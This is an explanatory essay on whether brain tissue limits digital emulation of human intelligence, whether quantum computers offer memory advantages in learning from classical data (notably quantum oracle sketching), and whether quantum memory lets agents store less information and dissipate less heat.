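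Chirimuuta concludes that human-like artificial general intelligence is not feasible on digital hardware. She expects building it would take dramatic breakthroughs in bioengineering or in new kinds of inorganic computing.

Human neurons are a good example of how physical properties can help a cell process signals. According to Shapira and colleagues, upper-layer human neurons can follow inputs that change 400 to 600 times a second, compared with 100 to 200 for rat neurons. Models suggest that this is because human neurons have larger dendrites, which draw in current and so make the voltage at the cell body change faster. An artificial neuron has no dendrites to speed it up, but the physics of a chip lets it easily follow much faster signals.

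### Whether efficiency ties the brain to its material

The philosopher Zoe Drayson replies that arguments like this misunderstand medium independence. According to Chirimuuta, Drayson accepts that the properties of neural tissue affect how the brain processes information, but argues that computing means implementing a formal system. Since formal systems are defined without reference to any material, Drayson concludes that computation in neurons is as medium independent as computation in electronics.

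Chirimuuta answers that engineers designed computers to implement formal systems, whereas brains evolved without any such design. Scientists leave out details when they model the brain, and a model's success does not show that the brain implements the model's mathematics. Even if the brain did, this would have little practical value if running the same formal system on other hardware took "a data centre the size of Asia". Drayson's reply therefore addresses what computation is, but leaves open how much hardware would be needed to run the brain's computations elsewhere.

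Paul Thagard also argues from energy, in a 2022 paper that Chirimuuta cites as a forerunner of her own. He contends that even if thinking is a kind of computation, other materials may need too much energy to carry it out. This is a strong objection to philosophers who treat energy as irrelevant, but how many materials it rules out depends on how much energy they would need.

The same applies to Chirimuuta's argument, because evolution had to work within much tighter energy limits than engineers do. She cites figures of about 17 watts for the brain and 2 megawatts for a large computing cluster, which is more than 100,000 times as much. An animal that needed 2 megawatts would starve, but organisations build and run such clusters every year. The brain's efficiency is good evidence that evolution could not have produced a digital brain, but much weaker evidence that engineers cannot build one.

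Brains also do not use every available property of their materials. A neuron's spikes are all nearly the same size, so a spike carries little information to distant cells beyond its timing. Chirimuuta herself notes that spikes use more energy than local chemical reactions, and that brains use them for signals that must travel far and arrive at a precise time. She also accepts that the need to control noise limits how many properties a brain can use. Saving resources therefore sometimes favours a simple, standardised signal. Memory also cannot depend on every physical detail, because most proteins in a synapse last only days or weeks, while memories can last for decades.

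Other evidence suggests that quite different cells can do the same job. In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of a small circuit that controls a crustacean's stomach, varying the strengths of its synapses and the properties of its neurons. Only about 450,000 versions, or 2%, produced a rhythm like the real one, so the details mattered. But some of these versions had very different settings from one another, so a description of the rhythm could omit much of what distinguishes one working circuit from another.

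Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru defend a position close to Chirimuuta's, which they call biological computationalism. *Biological computation and the nature of software* (2025) summarises three ways in which they think computation in the brain differs from computation in a digital machine:

- It mixes discrete events, such as spikes, with continuous changes, such as voltages.
- It has no clean division between software and hardware, or between an algorithm and its implementation.
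- The brain's metabolism and limited energy shape how it processes information.

One speaker in the recorded discussion *On biological and artificial consciousness* wants to work out formally what cells and groups of neurons can compute. That work could be useful whatever its outcome, but digital computers routinely simulate systems that mix sudden events with continuous change, such as a bouncing ball, and can include energy limits. The lack of a boundary between the brain's software and hardware is a greater obstacle, because it makes it hard to know which details a simulation can safely leave out. A faithful simulation would therefore require more computation, but this would not prevent a digital computer from reproducing the brain's functions.

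### Whether intelligence needs complicated neurons

A component can be more complex than its task requires. Accurately simulating the voltages inside a single logic gate requires solving differential equations, but a four-row table describes everything the gate contributes to a calculation. Beniaguev and colleagues tested their simulated neuron with a wide range of random inputs, many of which a living brain might never produce. ELSC's account of their work leaves it to future research to determine which of the neuron's abilities the brain uses.

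Spieler, Martius and Levina (2026), in *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons*, tested whether complex neurons are useful by building networks of leaky memory neurons and varying how complex each neuron was. The networks had to add two spoken digits or predict the next character in text from Wikipedia. For a fixed total number of adjustable parameters, the best networks had an intermediate number of moderately complex neurons, rather than very many simple ones or a few very complex ones. With more parameters, the best networks had both more neurons and more complex ones. On the text task, quadrupling a layer's parameter budget moved the best design from 512 neurons with 15 memory values each to 1,024 neurons with 25.

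These results support the idea that the brain's complicated neurons are a sensible use of limited resources. However, the researchers measured the budget in parameters, which, as they note, don't measure energy use in living tissue. They also tested only one family of model neurons, trained by a method that real neurons are unlikely to use.

A network can also make up for simpler neurons in other ways. Adorante, Spieler and Levina (2026), in *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity*, varied both the complexity of the neurons and their input wiring. Each neuron received either related inputs, such as neighbouring sound frequencies, or the same number of inputs chosen at random.

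Structured wiring improved accuracy in recognising spoken digits and hand gestures, but it helped less when the neurons were more complex. With the most complex neurons tested, random wiring did as well as structured wiring on the digits and almost as well on the gestures. The benefit of structure also disappeared when the researchers scrambled the order of the frequencies or the directions of movement, so it came from wiring that matched the task and not simply from having fewer inputs. For these tasks at least, a designer can choose between complex neurons and structured wiring.

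All these networks ran on conventional digital hardware. If complicated neurons turn out to be important to intelligence, programmers can include them, although each takes more computing than a simple unit.

### What it would cost to emulate a brain

Whole-brain emulation means simulating a particular brain in enough detail to reproduce its behaviour. The computing it requires depends enormously on how much detail is enough. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated the computing required for a human brain in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a 2008 report. The power figures in the table come from multiplying those estimates by Fischer and colleagues' rough value of 10<sup>−12</sup> joules per operation. They leave out the energy needed to move data, so real machines would need more power.

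| What the simulation includes | Operations per second | Power for arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Spiking neurons | 10<sup>18</sup> | 1 megawatt |
| Electrical activity throughout each neuron | 10<sup>22</sup> | 10 gigawatts |
| Concentrations of small molecules | 10<sup>25</sup> | 10 terawatts |
| Amounts of different proteins | 10<sup>26</sup> | 100 terawatts |
| Random behaviour of individual molecules | 10<sup>43</sup> | 10<sup>31</sup> watts |

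A simulation of spiking neurons is feasible, a full electrical simulation would need the output of several large power stations, and a simulation that included the brain's chemistry would need more than the world's average electricity use of about 3.5 terawatts. If chemistry at that level of detail is essential, Chirimuuta is right that emulating a brain is not feasible with present technology.

Physics allows much lower power for every row, though the last would remain infeasible. If each operation erased one bit at Landauer's limit, tracking the small molecules would take about 30 kilowatts. Tracking individual molecules would still take about 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> watts, more than 100,000 times the power of all the sunlight that reaches Earth. Only reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could use less power than this.

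In 2025, researchers from the Allen Institute in Seattle and Japan's University of Electro-Communications simulated a mouse cortex with about 9 million detailed neurons and 26 billion synapses. The supercomputer Fugaku, which draws roughly 30 megawatts, took about 32 seconds to simulate each second of brain activity. Simulating the human cortex's roughly 16 billion neurons in real time, with the same amount of computation per neuron, would take about 57,000 such machines and 1.7 terawatts, or half the world's electricity.

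Simplified models can require far less computation while keeping much of the detail. Beniaguev and colleagues' network ran several orders of magnitude faster than the detailed simulation it imitated. *Ultrafast simulation of large-scale neocortical microcircuitry with biophysically realistic neurons* (Oláh, Pedersen and Rowan, 2022) used the same idea to speed up simulations of circuits. Its networks reproduced the effects of NMDA receptors, including a neuron's ability to respond to inputs only if they arrive close together.

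The leaky memory neuron with branches gives an idea of how large the saving could be. If each of its 8,000 numbers takes part in one multiplication and one addition every millisecond, a neuron needs about 16 million operations a second. The 16 billion neurons of the human cortex would then need about 2.6 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second, which would draw 260 kilowatts under the table's assumptions. This figure is optimistic because human neurons are more complex than the rat cell the model imitates, and fetching the numbers from memory could easily take more energy than the arithmetic. The model also leaves out chemical signals and plasticity, so a cortex built from it would react without learning. Still, predicting a neuron's electrical output to the millisecond may take far less computation than the full simulation.

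Coarser models need even less computing power. Davison and Appukuttan (2022), in *A faster way to model neuronal circuitry*, note that an ordinary desktop computer can run models of the whole brain in which each equation represents hundreds of thousands or millions of neurons. Such models help explain how activity in different regions is coordinated, but they are far too coarse to represent what a particular brain has learned.

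Simulations with very simple neurons can sometimes reproduce more of what a brain does than Chirimuuta's argument might suggest. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues published a simulation of the fruit fly's brain, built from a map of its connections and more than 125,000 integrate-and-fire neurons. It had no detailed dendrites, and the only chemistry it included was whether each neuron excited or inhibited others. It still correctly predicted which neurons would respond to sugar and which would make the fly extend its mouthparts to feed. Chirimuuta also cites a 2018 study in which an extremely simplified model of part of the cortex did surprisingly well compared with a detailed one. Neither model comes close to reproducing every ability of the tissue, as her second condition requires, so the level of detail needed for a complete emulation is still unknown.

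### Equal performance from a different design

A machine does not have to emulate a brain to perform as well as one. Laydevant and colleagues cite Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. It won with an algorithm that suited its special-purpose chips and was not very brain-like. Digital AI systems have since reached expert level in much harder fields, including research mathematics, without imitating the brain's chemistry.

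Estimates of the computing power needed to match the brain's performance are accordingly much lower than those for copying it in detail. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second would be enough to match the human brain at its tasks, given the right software. That is a thousandth of Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for simulating spiking neurons. Carlsmith's estimate does not assume that the software would work as the brain does, but it is very uncertain, and nobody knows how to write all of that software.

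Chirimuuta accepts much of this. By "human-like" general intelligence she means a machine that has all human capacities, including consciousness and understanding, and that approximates the brain's own algorithms. She says that artificial networks may have, or come to have, "an alien form of information processing" that people may wish to call intelligence. Her argument is therefore mainly about copying human intelligence, and it sets no limit on how capable a different kind of digital learner could become.

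What the brain is made of could still matter for adaptation in a more limited way. Chirimuuta notes that plasticity depends on chemical processes that artificial networks leave out, and that these networks learn at very different rates from animals. If the missing chemistry explains part of the difference, it may do so by giving the brain a better learning rule. Programmers could then use that rule without simulating the molecules, unless it is too complicated to separate from the chemistry that carries it out.

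## Can a quantum computer learn from ordinary data what a classical machine cannot?

A classical computer can in principle simulate a quantum computer, or a brain molecule by molecule, but both simulations soon become impractical. Quantum computers can compute only the functions that classical ones can, so any advantage in learning must come from using less time, memory or data. Researchers spent years looking for a large and widely useful advantage on ordinary data, such as film reviews or medical records, without finding a convincing one. *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* (Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues, 2026) then proved that a very large advantage in memory exists.

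### What qubits hold and what they yield

The weights in a superposition are called amplitudes, and *n* qubits have 2<sup>*n*</sup> of them. The probability of measuring a particular string of bits is the square of its amplitude's size, so a qubit with amplitudes 0.6 and 0.8 gives 0 with probability 0.36 and 1 with probability 0.64. Thirty qubits have about a billion amplitudes, which seems enough to hold a large dataset.

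But measuring 30 qubits gives only 30 bits. In 1973 Alexander Holevo proved that no measurement can recover more than *n* bits of information stored in *n* qubits. The amplitudes are still useful because they can be negative and so cancel one another. A good quantum algorithm makes the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel, so that the few measured bits reveal a property of all the amplitudes together.

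Loading the data is just as hard. Most quantum learning algorithms require a computer that can look up every item of a dataset in superposition. A quantum random access memory could do this, but it would need about as many qubits as there are items. Correcting errors in those qubits might take a similar number of ordinary processors, and Zhao and colleagues point out that those processors could often solve the problem without the quantum computer. Another design needs few qubits but applies a separate operation for each item, so an ordinary memory has to store the list of operations. In both designs, the total memory grows in proportion to the data.

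### Classical algorithms that caught up

Even a learner that could access data in superposition might need as many examples as a classical one. In 2017 Srinivasan Arunachalam and Ronald de Wolf compared a classical learner, which receives random labelled examples, with a quantum learner, which receives superpositions of them. They proved that the two learners need the same number of examples, up to a constant factor, if both must cope with any distribution of examples. Their theorem does not limit either learner's memory, so a quantum learner might still need far less memory than a classical one.

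Some apparent exponential speedups also disappeared. In 2016 Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash published a quantum algorithm for recommending products that seemed exponentially faster than any classical method. Two years later Ewin Tang found a classical algorithm that was only polynomially slower, as Tang's teacher Scott Aaronson recounted in *Customers who liked this quantum recommendation engine might also like its dequantization*.

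The quantum algorithm relied on a data structure that could turn a customer's ratings into amplitudes. An ordinary computer with the same data structure can pick products at random, with probabilities proportional to the squares of the ratings, just as measuring the quantum state would. For ratings of 3, 4 and 0, the probabilities are 9/25, 16/25 and 0. The problem also assumes that a few shared tastes explain most of the ratings. Tang explains that when data follow so few patterns, any signal strong enough to extract from a quantum computer must also show up in a very small sample.

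*Does Data Complexity Predict Quantum Advantage?* (Pere, 2025) lists clustering, regression and support-vector machines among the problems that later classical algorithms of this kind can handle. These algorithms are as fast as the quantum ones, up to polynomial factors, but they still need memory to store the data.

### Flat training landscapes

Other researchers skipped the proofs and trained quantum circuits by trial and error, using an ordinary computer to adjust the settings. In 2018 Jarrod McClean and colleagues showed that for many randomly initialised circuits, the slope of the error shrinks exponentially as the circuit gains qubits, which makes the direction that reduces the error almost impossible to find. These flat regions are called barren plateaus.

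Suppose the typical slope is 2<sup>−*n*/2</sup> for *n* qubits, or about 3 × 10<sup>−8</sup> at 50 qubits. The computer can estimate the slope only by averaging random measurements, and detecting one this small takes around 10<sup>15</sup> runs. At a million runs a second, one small adjustment would take about 36 years. Circuits can also have exponentially many poor solutions where training gets stuck.

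Designers can avoid the plateau by restricting the circuit, but this may also remove the quantum advantage. Pere cites Marco Cerezo and colleagues, who argue that the absence of a plateau can be evidence that a classical computer could simulate the circuit efficiently. A restricted circuit may explore only a small part of the 2<sup>*n*</sup>-dimensional space, and a classical computer can often keep track of that part.

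Pere also tested quantum models on 27 datasets, with the hypotheses and decision rules fixed in advance. The quantum models did no better than guessing in 81.5% of the test conditions. One family beat logistic regression, a simple classical method, in 17% of conditions, but beat the best of six standard classical models in only 1%. Pere then built a dataset with a quantum structure. A measurement designed for that structure gave a large advantage, while general-purpose quantum models, which had to learn the structure, performed near chance.

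### Advantages that depend on unproven assumptions

In 2021 Yunchao Liu, Srinivasan Arunachalam and Kristan Temme described a classification task on ordinary data that a quantum computer can learn efficiently and a classical computer probably cannot. The task uses remainders of powers. For example, dividing successive powers of 2 by 11 leaves the remainders 2, 4, 8, 5, 10, 9, 7, 3, 6 and 1. If the first five are labelled "positive" and the rest "negative", the positive numbers in order of size are 2, 4, 5, 8 and 10, which show no obvious pattern. To find the pattern, a learner has to work out which power produced each number.

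This is the discrete logarithm problem. Quantum computers could solve it efficiently for numbers hundreds of digits long, using an algorithm that Peter Shor published in 1994. If no efficient classical algorithm exists, no efficient classical learner can do noticeably better than guessing on the new task. But nobody has proved that no such algorithm exists, and few natural datasets involve a hidden discrete logarithm.

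In *Generative quantum advantage for classical and quantum problems*, Huang, Broughton and colleagues (2025) used a 68-qubit processor to train models that generate data rather than classify it. The models produce strings of bits that follow a particular probability distribution. A classical computer can train such a model efficiently, but under standard conjectures it cannot efficiently generate new strings from the trained model. The distributions came from quantum circuits chosen because they are hard to imitate classically, so the experiment does not show that text or images follow such distributions.

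### Learning about quantum systems

The evidence for a quantum advantage is much stronger when the thing to be learned is quantum. In a conventional experiment, researchers measure each copy of a quantum state separately and analyse the results on an ordinary computer. With a quantum memory, they can keep one copy until the next arrives and measure the two together, which reveals relations between the copies that separate measurements miss. Hsin-Yuan Huang and colleagues proved in *Quantum advantage in learning from experiments* (2022) that this can exponentially reduce the number of experiments needed. They also demonstrated a substantial reduction on a noisy processor, using up to 40 qubits.

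In *Evidence of Quantum Machine Learning Advantage with Tens of Noisy Qubits*, Danaci, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked how large the saving would be on present hardware. In their task, each quantum state encodes a different hidden function, and the learner has to report how two of the function's values compare. The same rule determines which pairs of values count for every state. A quantum learner can discover this rule from training examples and then choose a measurement that suits it. The competing learner must measure every state in a fixed way before seeing the labels, but can then use unlimited classical computing power.

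With one type of noise at 10%, the best fixed-measurement method needed about 6 million copies of a 15-qubit state. The number grows roughly as 2<sup>1.5*n*</sup>, so a 30-qubit state would take about 35 trillion copies, or more than a year at one per microsecond. Danaci and colleagues call the task contrived. They simulated the quantum learner's circuit on up to 22 qubits and extrapolated to between 30 and 40, so their result is a forecast for existing devices rather than a test on one.

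*Noise threshold for learning with quantum memory* (2026) reports an experiment using nine entangled pairs of qubits on a superconducting processor. The quantum advantage grew exponentially with system size when noise in the memory was below a certain level, and shrank exponentially when noise was above it. Storing each memory qubit in three physical qubits turned a shrinking advantage into a growing one. Noisy qubits can therefore help a learner, but in all these studies the data came from a quantum device.

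### A small machine that sees each example once

Zhao and colleagues' theorems concern machines that learn from ordinary data with limited memory. The dataset has *N* items, each with *D* features and a label such as "positive" or "negative". The machine receives random examples from the dataset one at a time, updates its memory after each, and sees an earlier example again only if it happens to come up again. It must predict the label that a standard linear classifier, trained on the whole dataset, would give to a new item.

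A quantum computer can do this with a number of qubits polylogarithmic in *D*, meaning that it grows only as a fixed power of log *D*. It needs a number of examples roughly proportional to *N*. Given that many examples, a classical machine with memory of size *D*<sup>0.99</sup>, or any other power of *D* below 1, does hardly better than guessing. On data that meet the theorem's conditions, *N* and *D* are similar in size, so the result is much the same in terms of either. Zhao and colleagues proved similar theorems for solving systems of linear equations and for dimension reduction, which summarises many features, such as the activity of thousands of genes, in a few numbers.

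Unlike the advantage from discrete logarithms, this one does not depend on any conjecture about which problems are hard. It would remain even if the classical machine had unlimited time to compute between examples.

The gap is wider when the data keep changing, because the quantum computer then needs fewer examples as well as less memory. Suppose reviewers' vocabulary shifts from month to month, while the correct labels for the reviews to be classified stay the same. The quantum computer can finish before the vocabulary next shifts. A classical machine with too little memory needs superpolynomially more examples, a number that eventually exceeds every fixed power of *N*. To prove this, Zhao and colleagues combined many independent puzzles into one question, so that a single wrong answer makes the result wrong. A machine with only a slight advantage over guessing on each puzzle has almost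 none on the combined question, and each change in the data forces it to start again.

### How quantum oracle sketching works

An oracle is an operation that lets a quantum algorithm look up a whole table of data in superposition. Zhao and colleagues' method, quantum oracle sketching, builds an approximate oracle from individual examples. In the simplest case, the table assigns 0 or 1 to each of *N* entries, and the oracle reverses the sign of the amplitude for every entry whose value is 1. Amplitudes are complex numbers, which have an angle as well as a size, so the computer can reverse a sign gradually by turning the angle through 180 degrees.

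1. The computer holds a superposition of all *N* entries, which takes about log<sub>2</sub> *N* qubits.
2. A random example arrives, giving one entry and its value.
3. If the value is 1, the computer turns that entry's amplitude by 180 × *N*/*M* degrees, where *M* is the number of examples set aside for this query. It leaves the other amplitudes alone.
4. It discards the example.
5. After *M* examples, each entry has come up about *M*/*N* times. Every amplitude whose entry has the value 1 has therefore turned by about 180 degrees, which completes the query.
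6. The algorithm continues, and it builds each further query from new examples.

With four entries and 400 examples, each turn is 1.8 degrees. An entry should come up about 100 times, but chance typically makes the count about 9 too high or too low, an error of about 16 degrees. Four times as many examples would halve this error. Because probabilities are squares of amplitudes, the chance of a wrong result would fall to about a quarter. The error in a query is therefore proportional to *N*/*M*, the number of entries divided by the number of examples.

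The number of examples grows as the square of the number of queries, so ten times as many queries need a hundred times as many examples. To keep its total error at ε, an algorithm that makes *Q* queries must keep each query's error to at most ε/*Q*. Each query then takes about *NQ*/ε examples, so *Q* queries take about *NQ*<sup>2</sup>/ε. Zhao and colleagues proved that no other way of building queries from random examples can improve on this growth.

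In sketching, the rotations for different entries affect different amplitudes, so the errors from random data do not build on one another. With small random rotations in general, a single query could need about *N*<sup>2</sup> examples, which would cancel the advantage. Machine-learning data need a more elaborate version of sketching, because the tables contain numbers other than 0 and 1.

Reading out the result does not violate Holevo's bound, because the user needs only a label, not the billions of weights behind it. Zhao and colleagues also describe how to measure repeated copies of the final state and compile a short classical record, which an ordinary computer can use to label any suitable new item. Only the training then needs quantum hardware, but a classical machine with so little memory could not have produced the same classifier.

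### Why a small classical machine fails

The proof for classical machines uses data in which every useful fact is split between successive blocks of about *N* noisy examples. To recover a fact, the machine must remember part of one block while it reads the next. A machine with *S* bits of memory can carry at most *S* bits from one block to the next. *M* examples form about *M*/*N* blocks, so the machine can gather at most about *SM*/*N* bits.

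If a classical algorithm must look up *Q*<sub>C</sub> entries of the table to solve the problem, the classical machine needs *SM*/*N* to be at least about *Q*<sub>C</sub>. The quantum computer uses about *NQ*<sup>2</sup> examples. With the same number of examples, the classical machine needs at least about *Q*<sub>C</sub>/*Q*<sup>2</sup> bits of memory. For a problem that takes 10 quantum queries or 100 million classical ones, the classical machine therefore needs at least about a million bits.

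Zhao and colleagues apply this to a problem called Forrelation, which asks how closely one function matches the Fourier transform of another. A quantum computer needs a fixed number of queries, while a classical one needs nearly *N*. They then show how to turn the problem into a classification task. The formula also suggests that some quantum algorithms that lost their exponential speed advantage to classical algorithms modeled on them may still save a great deal of memory, if they need fewer queries than the square root of the number a classical algorithm needs.

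### An example with a billion features

Consider a dataset of a billion items with a billion possible features, where each item has at most 100 features that are not zero and each feature occurs in at most 100 items. For predicting one label, Zhao and colleagues count the qubits as

2⌈log<sub>2</sub>(*N* + 2*D*)⌉ + ⌈log<sub>2</sub>(*s* + 1)⌉ + 3,

where *s* is the limit of 100 and the brackets mean rounding up. Here *N* + 2*D* is 3 billion, whose logarithm rounds up to 32, and the logarithm of 101 rounds up to 7. The total is 64 + 7 + 3 = 74 qubits, plus one ordinary number for a running average. The table assumes 4 bytes for each classical number.

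| Method | What it keeps | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Storing the dataset | up to 100 billion non-zero values | about 400 gigabytes |
| Classical streaming | a billion weights | about 4 gigabytes |
| Oracle sketching | a quantum state and one number | 74 logical qubits |

Doubling both the items and the features would double the classical figures and add two qubits. But 4 gigabytes fits in a laptop's memory, so the saving has little practical value at this size. The theorem does not rule out using a laptop either, since a billion to the power 0.99 is about 800 million, and a theorem about growth gives no exact threshold for a particular dataset.

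The quantum computer would also need far more examples. If the algorithm makes 100 queries with a total error of 0.1, the simple formula gives 10<sup>9</sup> × 100<sup>2</sup>/0.1, or 10<sup>14</sup> examples. At a million examples a second, one run would take about three years, and predicting a label takes many runs. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems give impractically large estimates for real datasets. They think the true requirement may be much lower, and that running many of the rotations in parallel could save time.

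### What the theorems require

The quantum algorithm's guarantee holds only for data that meet several conditions:

- Each item has few non-zero features, and each feature occurs in few items.
- The calculation is well-conditioned, so that small errors in the data do not cause large errors in the solution.
- A linear classifier fits the labels at least slightly.
- The new item is not too close to the boundary between the two labels.

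The number of examples needed rises steeply as the data depart from these conditions. The general upper limit on that number includes the seventh power of *s*, so doubling *s* can multiply the limit by 128.

The classical machine fails only if its memory is too small. With memory roughly proportional to the size of the dataset, it can store everything and solve the problem, and Zhao and colleagues note that it may be faster than the quantum computer because classical operations are quicker. *The Virtuous Cycle of Quantum-Classical Machine Learning* (2026) lists as the main limitation that the quantum advantage requires too many features to fit easily in memory. This could happen at a particle collider, which produces more data than anyone can keep. The advantage is less relevant to a company that already stores its data.

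The lower limit on classical memory also comes from specially constructed datasets. A classical method needs the large memory if it must work on every dataset the conditions allow, including these, but one that exploits some regularity in film reviews might need less. *Unleashing the Advantage of Quantum AI*, a Quantum Frontiers blog post about the work, calculates that 300 logical qubits could outperform a classical machine made from every atom in the observable universe, though only with a dataset and running time on the same scale. According to the post, the results have no immediate use for large language models because they cover linear methods.

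### Film reviews and gene expression

Zhao and colleagues estimated the saving on four real datasets, including film reviews and the gene activity of single blood cells. They found that oracle sketching would need fewer than 60 logical qubits and would save about four orders of magnitude compared with classical streaming methods, and about six compared with methods that store the data.

The researchers used an ordinary computer to find the solution that the quantum algorithm would eventually reach, and measured its accuracy. They did not use a quantum computer, and simulating the full quantum circuits would have been too demanding. They then calculated the number of qubits from a formula. The comparison gives every method as many examples as it needs, so it does not show how long the quantum computer would take.

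The researchers tried hard to find good classical competitors. Two adaptive methods, which learn which features to store exactly, raised accuracy by up to 7 percentage points at medium memory sizes. But on three of the datasets, every streaming method still needed more than 10,000 stored numbers to match the quantum result.

These amounts of memory are small in absolute terms. Even 60 million numbers, a million times the number of qubits, would need only 240 megabytes, which any phone has. The comparison also treats a logical qubit and a stored number as equal units, and leaves out the classical electronics that control the qubits and correct their errors. The datasets are therefore useful for checking how the requirements grow, but they give no practical reason to use a quantum computer.

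### How many logical qubits exist

An error-correcting code spreads each logical qubit over several physical qubits, so that a fault in one need not ruin the calculation. Rojas (2026) reported in December, in *A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes*, that a machine had used 70 logical qubits in one calculation. That is more than the 60 needed for the film reviews and close to the 74 in the example with a billion features.

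The number of logical qubits in a machine depends on what counts as one. Ivezic (2026), in *Infleqtion 30 Logical Qubits Rely on Error Detection*, describes a machine that encoded 30 logical qubits in 80 atoms. Its code can detect a single error but cannot correct it, so the operators have to discard the affected runs. This is unworkable for long calculations because nearly every run contains an error.

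Oracle sketching needs very long calculations because the quantum state has to survive until all the examples have been processed. Hughes (2026), in *'A new record in quantum error correction'*, reports a record-low failure rate of 0.0005%, or one in 200,000, on Quantinuum's Helios processor. If a failure were that likely with each example, a run would almost certainly fail long before it had read a billion of them. Using more examples doesn't solve this. *Practical Considerations for Processing Massive Classical Data via Quantum Oracle Sketching* (2026) points out that extra examples make the oracle more accurate but also require more quantum operations, each of which could fail.

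## Does quantum memory make a better agent, and can an agent be wholly quantum?

Zhao and colleagues' scheme needs qubits only during training. Other researchers ask whether qubits would also help a system act on what it has learned. Physicists have proved that quantum memory lets some agents store less information and release less heat than any classical agent that behaves the same way. But an agent with no classical parts may be unable to make decisions.

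### What an agent has to remember

An agent receives one input after another and responds to each. Elliott, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Quantum adaptive agents with efficient long-term memories*, define one by five things:

- the inputs it can receive;
- the outputs it can give;
- its possible memory states;
- a rule that assigns a memory state to every history of inputs and outputs;
- a policy that uses the memory state and the current input to choose an output and update the memory.

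A strategy gives the probability of each output for every input and history. An agent could follow any strategy by storing its whole history, but it rarely needs to. *How Quantum Agents Can Change Which Strategies Are More Complex* (Kechrimparis, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that watches repeated coin flips and reports whether each one matches the flip two steps earlier. The agent only needs to store the last two flips, which takes two bits.

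Two histories belong to the same causal state if, after either one, the agent must produce the same output probabilities for every possible sequence of future inputs. An agent never needs to tell such histories apart, so the smallest exact classical agent has one memory state for each causal state. If it is in state *s* with probability *p<sub>s</sub>*, its memory holds −Σ *p<sub>s</sub>* log<sub>2</sub> *p<sub>s</sub>* bits on average. The coin-watcher has four equally likely causal states, so its memory holds 2 bits.

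Classical memory keeps different causal states perfectly distinct, even when they lead to almost the same behaviour. Suppose an agent answers "yes" 50% of the time in one state and 51% in another. Nobody watching the agent could be certain which state it had been in, so some of the stored information never affects what the agent does. Quantum states can instead overlap, and the more they overlap, the less information the memory holds. An overlap of 0 means a measurement can tell two states apart with certainty, and an overlap of 1 means they are identical. Elliott and colleagues give a procedure for storing causal states as overlapping quantum states, and prove that the overlap cannot exceed the similarity of the behaviour that follows.

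### Two questions and one qubit

Jayne Thompson, Riechers and colleagues illustrate the saving with a simple game in *Energetic advantages for quantum agents in online execution of complex strategies* (2025). At each step, Bob randomly asks Alice either "Are you hungry?" or "Do you like sheep?" If he repeats the previous question, she must repeat her previous answer. If he switches, she must answer at random.

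A classical Alice needs four memory states, one for each combination of last question and last answer, while a quantum Alice needs only a single qubit. One measurement distinguishes the qubit's states 0 and 1, and another distinguishes two equal superpositions of them, called + and −. Each pair of perfectly distinguishable states is a basis. Measuring + or − in the 0/1 basis gives a random result, as does measuring 0 or 1 in the +/− basis. Alice uses the 0/1 basis for hunger and the +/− basis for sheep.

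| Last exchange | Qubit | Next answer about hunger | Next answer about sheep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry: yes | 0 | yes | random |
| Hungry: no | 1 | no | random |
| Sheep: yes | + | random | yes |
| Sheep: no | − | random | no |

The measurement also updates the memory, because it leaves the qubit in the state that matches the new answer.

To find the energy cost, Thompson and colleagues use Landauer's limit of *kT* ln 2 per erased bit. The least work per step, in units of *kT* ln 2, is

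*D* + *I* − *H*.

*D* is the randomness of the blank register on which the agent writes its answer, here 1 bit. *I* is the information the memory stores about the latest question and answer. *H* is the randomness of the answer once the question is known, also 1 bit. The classical memory stores both the question and the answer, so *I* is 2 bits and the work is 1 + 2 − 1 = 2. A qubit can store only 1 bit, so the quantum agent's work is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1.

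Alice's answers are partly predictable from earlier ones, so the finished record is more orderly than the blank registers were. This order stores 0.5 *kT* ln 2 of this work per step, and the rest becomes heat. The table converts the figures to joules at 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature.

| | Classical agent | Quantum agent |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 2 bits | 1 qubit |
| Work per step | 2 *kT* ln 2 = 5.7 × 10<sup>−21</sup> J | 1 *kT* ln 2 = 2.9 × 10<sup>−21</sup> J |
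| Heat per step | 1.5 *kT* ln 2 = 4.3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> J | 0.5 *kT* ln 2 = 1.4 × 10<sup>−21</sup> J |

The heat comes from storing information that turns out to be useless. The memory determines the answer only when the next question repeats the last one, which happens half the time, so it holds just 0.5 bits of information about the next exchange. To have those 0.5 bits, the classical agent stores 2 bits and the quantum agent stores 1. With either memory, an agent that could collect many questions before answering would waste almost nothing per question, so the quantum advantage exists only because the agent must answer each question before hearing the next.

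At a billion steps a second, the quantum agent would save only about a tenth of a millijoule of energy in a year. By Fischer and colleagues' rough figure, a graphics processor uses as much energy in one operation as the quantum agent saves in 350 million steps. The calculation assumes ideal conditions, in which the used working qubits of many agents are reset together and very slowly. In practice, the extra energy that Neuser and colleagues calculated for erasing a qubit could easily cancel the saving.

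### When quantum memory helps

Thompson and colleagues prove that a quantum agent can use less energy than every classical agent with the same strategy if and only if two conditions hold:

1. There are two causal states that no series of questions could tell apart with certainty.
2. The latest inputs and outputs carry some information about whether the agent is in one of those states.

In Alice's game, "hungry: yes" and "sheep: yes" meet the first condition. If Bob asks about hunger, the first state always gives "yes" and the second gives "yes" half the time, so a "yes" doesn't tell Bob for certain which state he has. "Hungry: yes" and "hungry: no" do not meet the condition, because asking about hunger always tells them apart. Quantum memory therefore gives no saving to an agent that must recall exact facts, such as the coin-watcher.

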